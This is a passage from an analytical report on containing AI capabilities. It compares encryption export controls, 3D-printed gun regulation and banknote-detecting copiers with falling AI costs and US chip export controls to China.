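| How many makers? | Any competent programmer | A few main companies | Anyone with a 3D printer | Few companies make colour copiers |
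| Scarce physical input? | None | The nearly finished frame | None | Special paper and inks, for a good forgery |
| Can anyone see a violation in time? | Rarely | Often, because companies advertise and ship kits | Usually only after police find the gun | Often, when someone tries to spend the note |
| Do users gain from staying legal? | Companies do, private users hardly | Sellers do, but not buyers who would fail a background check | Hobbyists do, criminals don't | Copier makers and nearly all their customers do |
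| Cost of one more copy | Almost nothing | The price of another kit | Nothing for the file, a little plastic for the gun | Paper, ink and the risk of getting caught |

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, spies and diplomats, and US law listed it as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The government wanted to keep strong encryption scarce abroad so that the NSA could go on reading other countries' messages.

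Older encryption systems used the same key to lock and unlock a message, so two people had to share it secretly beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption, in which each person has two keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key will unlock it. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA.

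Scientific American described RSA in August 1977 and told readers they could write to MIT for the full paper. An NSA employee had just warned a professional body for engineers that publishing such work might break export rules. MIT stopped mailing the paper while it sought advice, then sent it out.

A mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found essentially the same method in 1973. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, but this kept the method from others for only four years, because the MIT team worked it out independently.

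RSA was too slow to be very useful on the small computers of the 1970s. By 1991 an ordinary personal computer could run it, and Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Someone posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

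The export rules covered software but not printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Supporters took more than 6,000 printed pages of a 1997 version to Europe, where volunteers scanned them and rebuilt the program.

### The Clipper chip and weak keys

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and could combine the halves if investigators had legal authority to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people bought the chip anyway. Using it was voluntary, and the encryption software PGP was free and gave the government no key.

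Software companies could meanwhile export products with short keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer can try them one after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of values to try, so a 128-bit key has 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, times as many.

In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the export version of the Netscape browser, which used a 40-bit key, in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Falling computer prices had undermined the policy by letting private citizens run strong encryption and by making the weak encryption that companies could legally export almost useless.

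Foreign customers could also buy encryption from suppliers outside the United States. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

### The Bernstein case and the retreat of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. He sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The following year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

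In May 1999, an appeals panel agreed with Bernstein, two to one, that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained speech. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The case therefore left no binding appeal ruling, although opponents of AI licensing still use its argument.

Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review. People who published source code openly only had to notify the government. Restrictions on embargoed countries remained.

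Cheap computers and open publication made it impossible for the controls to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it. But a government can leave an ineffective rule in place for decades, and this one probably gave up mainly because of commercial demand. Online shops and banks needed secure connections, and American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals. The Bernstein case added to the pressure, but PGP would have been available around the world even if Bernstein had lost.

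The controls did delay the use of strong encryption. Most people abroad used the encryption that came with their browser, which for much of the 1990s was the weak version. But criminals and foreign ministries could easily get stronger encryption, so the delay mainly affected the people the NSA had least reason to watch. The controls also left a security hole. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

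### Encryption mainly protects its users

One objection to using this history as a precedent is that encryption mostly helps defenders. It protects bank accounts, medical records and private conversations, though it also helps criminals hide. The world coped well with its release, but that is weak evidence about how the world would cope with a technology that favours attackers.

The objection is correct about harm. It also makes the encryption case weaker evidence that controls must fail, since companies, judges and much of the public opposed these controls because encryption was useful. A program useful only for attacking people would have fewer supporters, and a government might keep a ban on it for much longer.

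In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA had built and had every reason to guard. A month later, criminals or spies used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Computers with a fix that Microsoft had released in March were safe from EternalBlue, but the authorities could not recall the tool once people had copied it. The same problem arises when a developer publishes an AI model's weights.

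### Gun files and gun kits

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, citing the arms export rules it had once used to restrict encryption. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and others reposted them.

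Defense Distributed sued, and in 2018 the government settled by agreeing to let it publish its gun files. A federal judge declared the settlement illegal in 2019, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). The Commerce Department later took over the control and still requires a licence to post certain gun files online. Anyone who searched could find the Liberator files throughout the dispute.

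Gun kits were easier to regulate than files. US law treats one part of a gun, the frame or receiver that holds the firing mechanism, as the firearm itself. A commercial manufacturer must put a serial number on it, and a licensed dealer must check the buyer's background. Some companies avoided both requirements by selling nearly finished frames, often in a kit with all the other parts. Guns built from these parts became known as ghost guns because police usually can't trace them.

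In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ruled that many of these products counted as firearms, so their makers would have to get licences, add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in Bondi v. VanDerStok in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote of one product that an "ordinary person, using ordinary tools, can finish the frame in minutes", as Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025) reports.

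The challengers had argued that the whole rule went beyond the Gun Control Act of 1968. The government therefore needed to show only that the Act covers some kits and unfinished frames, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Howe notes that the justices left room for challenges over particular products (*Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*).

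The Court did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that it was unconstitutional because it violated the right to bear arms and was too vague about when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. His order protects only Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, and only for some of the company's products, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). The rule still applies to other sellers.

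### Did the kit rules work?

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* counts the suspected home-made guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing. The count includes printed guns and small devices that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously.

| Year | Home-made guns recovered and traced |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 |
| 2018 | 2,648 |
| 2019 | 5,926 |
| 2020 | 8,504 |
| 2021 | 19,273 |
| 2022 | 27,232 |
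| 2023 | 27,490 |

Recoveries more than doubled in 2021 and grew by another 41% in 2022, but by less than 1% in 2023, the first full year of the new rule. ATF thinks that police also became better at recognising and reporting these guns, which would exaggerate the earlier growth. If reporting was still improving in 2023, the true number may have fallen. The figures are a rough guide to crime, since police also trace many guns that they merely find or seize from people who shouldn't have them. Violent crimes account for only about 10% of all gun traces (Asher 2026, *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*).

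New York's figures suggest that the restrictions on kits had some effect. Police there had seized 304 ghost guns by 10 August 2024, but only 168 by the same date in 2025 and 199 in 2026. Kriegstein (2026) reports in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* that the police credit enforcement, lawsuits against makers and sellers, and laws restricting shipments into the city. The police have an interest in crediting their own work, but the explanation is plausible because lawsuits and state bans drove Polymer80, once the leading kit maker, out of business in 2024. As with the two methamphetamine suppliers in 1995, much of the supply had come from one source.

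Criminals can use printed guns as a substitute, though, and the New York police say they are finding more of them. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, collected figures from about two dozen police departments. Those departments recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to TRT World's *Untraceable 3D-printed weapons may soon surpass 'ghost guns' on US streets*. The 2024 total is still small, and better detection may explain some of the increase.

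In a 2021 Wisconsin case, investigators searched the home of a convicted felon and found 3D printers, design files and gun parts in the basement. He had traded some of his guns for methamphetamine. One finished plastic pistol did not set off the type of metal detector that airports use.

Controls on kits had more effect than controls on files because a kit is a physical product. A company has to advertise its kits, and for each new customer it has to make one, take payment and ship it. Those steps leave evidence, and the company has money it can lose in court. A website can delete a gun file, but everyone who downloaded it still has a complete copy.

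ATF has no authority over printer makers or the websites that host designs, though some help voluntarily. Manhattan's district attorney persuaded one large design platform to find and remove gun files, which may deter a curious teenager but won't stop someone willing to look elsewhere. Colorado lawmakers considered a bill that critics feared would criminalize possessing gun files with intent to manufacture. According to Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*, the version that became law in 2026 instead targets people who knowingly print working guns or parts.

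### Blocking guns inside the printer

New York and California want 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. New York passed the first such law in May 2026. It would require printers to compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. The requirement would start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if a group of experts finds that the technology isn't ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026).

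California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September 2026, is more tentative. It depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard for the blocking technology. The state must then decide whether the technology is feasible, and has up to two years to publish requirements. The sales restriction would begin a year after that. If no standard exists by July 2029, the state can stop looking for one, and the restriction may never begin (*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law*, 2026).

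The Los Angeles Times reports that Julian Chultarsky, an account manager at the shape-recognition software company Physna, says the technology is ready. Bill Decker, who heads a 3D printing trade association, supports both states' legislation but said "it's not going to work". Comparing files with known designs is fairly simple, but a user can evade this check by changing a part's dimensions or printing it in pieces. Software that looks for anything gun-like would catch more of these changes but would also block harmless tubes, brackets and levers, according to TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*.

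California's law also exempts printers that people already own. Decker estimates that there are more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide, and some run open-source software that the owner can modify. As with older DNA synthesisers, the unrestricted machines will remain in use until they wear out. Blocking software could still stop impulsive or unskilled users, and that benefit might be worth having if the software rarely interfered with lawful printing, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

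### Why banknotes are different

Supporters of printer blocking often cite colour copiers as a precedent. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed that a new colour copier refused to copy banknotes. He traced the refusal to a pattern of five small circles, repeated across the note. He called it the EURion constellation because it looked like the stars of Orion and he had found it on euro notes. Many other currencies use it too. Copiers that detect the pattern stop or spoil the copy.

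A group of central banks also developed software that recognises images of banknotes, and gave it to companies that make printers and image editors. Adobe included it in Photoshop in 2003. The central banks did not tell Adobe how the detection worked, which made it harder to evade. Many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots that encode the machine's serial number, so investigators may be able to trace a forgery that the software misses.

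Few companies made colour copiers, so the central banks could negotiate with nearly all of them. Those companies had little reason to refuse, because hardly any customer has a lawful need for a realistic copy of a banknote. Central banks also design the notes and can add a mark for machines to find, whereas a person who designs a gun for 3D printing will not add a mark to help the printer block it. The banknote detector looks for the same few marks, which a harmless document is unlikely to contain.

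Counterfeiting is rare, at least in the euro area. The European Central Bank withdrew about 554,000 counterfeit notes in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes in circulation, up from 12 per million in 2021. It is unclear how much banknote detection in copiers contributes to this low rate. In Canada, the rate peaked at 470 per million in 2004, when many copiers could already detect banknotes, and fell below 50 by 2011. Over that period, Canada also issued notes that were harder to forge and taught shopkeepers to check them.

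Digital forgery continued despite the banknote detection built into copiers and some image editors. In the United States, digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in 1995, but about half of them a decade later, as home scanners and inkjet printers became common. Some image editors, including the open-source program GIMP, have no banknote detection. The blocking most likely deters casual forgers, who would otherwise need only an office copier.

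Central banks can tolerate that because the copier is only one layer of protection. A forger still has to persuade someone to accept each note, and a shopkeeper can feel the paper or look for the watermark. If the shopkeeper misses a fake €50 note, the loss is limited to €50.

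## How fast does the cost of AI fall, and which cost matters?

Using a copied AI model takes chips and electricity, which can cost far more than the paper and ink for a counterfeit banknote or the plastic for a downloaded gun design. Four costs matter for containment: training a new frontier model, reproducing a capability that someone else already has, copying finished weights, and running a model on a task. Training at the frontier gets more expensive every year, while reproducing an old capability gets cheaper. Copying has always cost almost nothing. Reports that AI is getting dramatically cheaper are nearly always about the cost of running a model.

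### GPT-3 and its successors

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, could write passable paragraphs and answer simple questions. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing power, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Pilz and colleagues add that by 2022 a company called Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 at about one-tenth of that cost. Mosaic sold training services, so its figure deserves some caution.

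GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 350 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in about eight hours. OpenAI never published the weights, so an outsider would have had to steal them. By 2024 outsiders no longer needed to do that. Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, matched GPT-3's score on a broad test of knowledge. Its weights take up about 6 gigabytes, and anyone can download them.

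Running GPT-3 means holding its weights in memory, which takes at least five 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. These can cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Most users paid OpenAI to run the model for them. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. Appenzeller put the price of GPT-3-level output at $60 per million tokens in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. The small Meta model also runs on an ordinary laptop.

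The price of output matching the quality of GPT-3.5, the somewhat stronger model behind the first ChatGPT, fell similarly. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which put it at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024.

To keep GPT-3's abilities scarce, a government would have had to monitor a handful of companies in 2020 and everyone with a laptop by 2024.

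### Training costs at the frontier and behind it

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. Since 2023, each dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance every year. That offsets only part of the growth in compute, and training costs still rise about 3.5-fold a year.

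Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Developers have responded by buying more chips. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. That is its total bill, including serving customers, so it is much more than the cost of training one model.

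Pilz and colleagues explain how training can become both more expensive and cheaper. Suppose a developer invests i dollars. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms convert the operations into performance, so that

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As both functions improve over time, a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model each year, and a given level of performance needs a smaller budget. Pilz and colleagues call these the performance effect and the access effect. The same progress helps the leader move ahead and lets others reach the leader's earlier level of performance.

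Several estimates suggest that the cost of reproducing a capability falls about three- to fourfold a year. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of 3.8 a year. Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies a factor of 3.2. For language models generally, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, or by a factor of 2.8 a year. Combining that with Epoch's figure of 49% a year for hardware gives a factor of about 4.

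The agreement is partly luck, because Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. These figures also cover only the compute for a successful training run, and a newcomer has to pay for staff, data and failed attempts too. But a newcomer may spend less if it trains on the outputs of a stronger model, a method called distillation.

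Suleyman's forecast that 200 million people might be able to train very powerful models within a decade was about this cost. A fourfold annual fall, if it lasted ten years, would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $100. That makes the forecast more plausible than it sounds, provided "very powerful" means as powerful as the models of 2023. Nobody knows whether the cost will keep falling that fast for ten years, and the best models will be more powerful by then.

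### Why price studies get such different answers

The cost of running a model is easier to study, because companies publish their prices. Researchers usually choose a score on a benchmark, or standard test, and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch did this with prices per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises the result as a fall of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The annual rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score.

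A price per token can mislead, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that charges half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens costs five times as much to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by the price at the time. They recovered old prices from archived web pages and fitted the equation

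log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t,

where t is time in years and the logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score.

For models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. The result for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 data points, and the margin of error included a price rise. Prices also fell much faster for strong models than for weak ones. On the science test, they fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group and only 1.7-fold for the worst-scoring group.

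Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On the science test, prices of open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Better hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms. The difference between 4.6 and the overall 5.3 probably reflects shrinking profit margins. This matters for containment because someone who runs a stolen or downloaded model benefits from better chips and algorithms but not from sellers cutting their margins.

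In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch published a longer series that also counts the tokens used. They estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives their most dramatic example, in which OpenAI's o3 model could answer 81% of the questions on the graduate science test at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, achieved the same score for $0.0004 per question.

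The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year), and the rate slows to 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) after two years. One possible reason, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to offer a new ability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. If so, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out, the cost of producing the answers may be falling more slowly than the price. Developers may also train models to do well on popular tests, which would make prices appear to fall faster than they do for useful work.

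Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute reached a much lower figure in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Zhu combined scores from many benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated how the posted price per token changed at a fixed level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 the price fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, with a wide 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Almost all of the fall came in a few months when new models offered more capability for a similar price, rather than from companies cutting the price of existing models. From January to July 2026 there was no clear fall.

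Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. The first version of the study reported a result, but the November 2026 version withdraws it because the data are not enough to tell whether the price rose or fell. The data include only one count of the tokens each model uses, taken in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply it to all earlier months.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
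|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Price per token, cheapest model at a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a given score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of the cheapest route to a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, all benchmarked models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
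| Zhu | Price per completed task | April 2025 to July 2026 | Unclear |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhu measured the market as a whole, as a statistics office would, while Emberson and Roodman followed a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu's data on tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure. But switching doesn't explain the whole difference, because when Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above a capability threshold, the price per token fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold.

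For containment, the price of the cheapest adequate model matters more than the market average, because someone trying to evade a control needs only one such model. I would therefore give more weight to the studies by Gundlach et al. and Emberson et al., but I would treat the 13-fold figure as a rate for test questions that may not apply to long, practical work.

### How far open-weight models trail

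Pilz and colleagues note that when a developer publishes a model's weights, others can avoid the cost of training. A free copy of a capability therefore becomes available once some developer publishes an open-weight model that is good enough.

Epoch found in two 2024 studies that open-weight models were between a few months and about a year behind the best closed ones, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The gap may have changed since. In 2025, Epoch also found that open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. This second gap is more relevant to a person working alone, who may not have access to a data centre.

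A gap in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch's general index of capability has risen by 14 points a year, so a six-month lag equals seven points. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, for models that don't reason at length before answering, a seven-point gap would have been a 14-month lag. A short lag can therefore mean that the followers are close in capability, that each month brings more progress, or both.

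An average across benchmarks is also a poor guide to any one dangerous skill. A developer might publish a model that is months behind the best models overall but nearly as good at finding software flaws, or one that writes well but is no use to a hacker. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models still made the fewest errors. An open model may therefore already be the cheapest option for dangerous tasks that need only moderate performance, but tasks that need the very best performance may not be possible with open models until later.

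The gap between the largest investors and others could widen. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest investors have raised their spending faster and may keep their best algorithms secret. The gap could also widen if the few companies that publish strong models stop, either for commercial reasons or because a government tells them to.

### What a free copy still needs

Getting the best results from a model may take much more hardware than the memory needed to hold it. Modern models can use more compute on a hard problem by reasoning for longer or trying several approaches. The model's owner pays for this run-time compute on every task, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

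*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a small experiment on software repairs in which an AI agent given the original bug report solved one task 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% at high effort. A user who could afford only the low setting would have underestimated the model. Clearer instructions also raised the success rate to over 99%. On most of the other tasks, the agent nearly always succeeded at any setting.

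Getting the best results models can achieve can cost much more. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. They estimate that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed score fell. If the price of compute falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much compute, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science test, holding cost constant roughly halved the apparent rate of progress.

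The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference costs will be a lasting burden, because companies can't spread them over many users as they do with training costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of a given capability falls quickly even if each use has to be paid for. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a related question by counting an AI's success only if it cost less than a set fraction of a human's pay for the same work, ranging from a quarter to one thirty-second. Models succeeded less often on longer tasks, but when they did succeed, the cost was more likely to be within the limit.

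Epoch's argument is stronger for abilities that are a year or two old, and Ord's is stronger for the newest ones, which a government would most want to delay. The cost of run-time compute also limits how often people can use an ability more than whether they can use it at all. A criminal who needs one answer can pay $3,000 for it, but attacking ten thousand companies would cost $30 million at that price.

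### Which cost each control acts on

| Control | Training a frontier model | Reproducing a capability | Copying weights | Running a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Raise the cost | Raise it, but by less as training needs fewer chips | No effect | Raise it, mainly for large-scale use |
| Licences for developers | Require permission | Require permission if the rule covers such a small project | No direct effect | No direct effect |
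| Secure storage and limits on publishing weights | No effect | Little effect | Prevent it until the first leak | No effect on anyone who already has a copy |
| Limits on online access | No effect | Can make distillation harder | No effect | Keep some users off the developer's own service |

No single control covers all four costs. Chip controls come closest, since they affect every cost except that of copying.

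## Can controls on AI chips work like controls on other components?

AI developers train and run their largest models on specialised chips. A government can stop these chips at a border, which it cannot do with an encryption program or a file for printing a gun. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. It wants to delay China's progress in AI, particularly military AI, by keeping the most powerful chips scarce there.

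### Why chips look controllable

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, in a data centre whose size and power supply are hard to hide. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, and two users can't use the same computing power at once. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed.

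Very few companies can make these chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones. TSMC depended on machines that print extremely fine patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML made them. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new competitor is unlikely to appear soon.

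Detection has limits, because a data centre may be underground or inside another industrial site, and finding it doesn't reveal which models it runs.

Sastry and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for regulating a technology through its inputs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise compares tracking chips with controlling chemical precursors and the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. The comparison with precursors is strong on some points and weak on others.

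| | AI chips | Chemical precursors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A large data centre is easy to see, a few smuggled servers aren't | A large plant is easy to see, a small lab isn't |
| Denying access | The holder can cut off a user at any time | The supplier has no control after delivery |
| Counting | Separate units of known speed | Weight or volume, which production losses can obscure |
| Suppliers | One or two companies at key stages | From a few distributors to thousands of pharmacies |
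| Substitutes | Weaker chips in larger numbers, or better algorithms | Other chemicals or production methods |
| Lifetime | Years | A single batch |
| Use from abroad | Possible over the internet | Impossible |

Chips have fewer suppliers than most precursors and are easier to count, but a data centre that loses its supplier keeps running on the chips it has. Developers must keep buying chips to stay at the frontier, but someone content with last year's capability may never need another.

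### Rules and workarounds, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US export controls on AI chips. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes the October 2022 rule, which covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and some of the equipment for making them. The limits applied to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with one another, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover those versions. BIS said its rules were meant to restrict China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them.

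Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits. Fentanyl suppliers got around new precursor lists in much the same way, but Nvidia acted openly and lawfully. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and to more chipmaking equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

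In its last days, the Biden administration also tried to control where AI chips went in the rest of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted countries into tiers and added a control on the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The US government also changed course on the H20. It began requiring licences for sales to China in April 2025, then promised in July to grant them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" in trade talks (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Chinese companies could see that their supply depended on those talks, so they had good reason to invest in domestic chips whatever the current rule allowed.

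### The H200 decision

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but can still train large modern models. Officials apparently hoped that selling the H200 would slow China's push for chip independence while the United States kept its lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government would collect a 25% charge there.

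BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. BIS would now judge each application for such licences on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse. Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or exceed half the number of the same chip they had shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips.

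In November 2026, a congressional committee released licensing records for AI chip exports to China. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

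None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. This may be partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese AI developers from buying the H200, to steer demand to domestic chips. The licences are therefore evidence of American policy and Chinese demand, but they did not add 880,000 chips to China's supply.

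### How many chips do smugglers move?

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because the center had to extrapolate from reported deals and other indirect evidence.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $50,000 with its share of the server, that would be 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at the same pace, which falls within the think tank's range. Prosecutions give a firmer but much lower figure, and they cover only the networks that investigators found. In December 2025, the Justice Department described one network that had exported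 or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

These figures are rough, but the licences that BIS approved in six months covered about six times as many chips as the think tank's central estimate for a year of smuggling. If the approved chips had shipped, the government's own licensing decisions would have had a larger effect than smuggling.

Enforcement can also be slow. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite New York Times reporting that Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List,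 so exporters now need a licence to supply them. Commerce did not have to win a criminal case first, just as the DEA did not when it revoked a chemical distributor's registration. But a listing restricts only future sales, so Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips without importing them. For example, it can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, upload its data and download the trained model. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of this expansion to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

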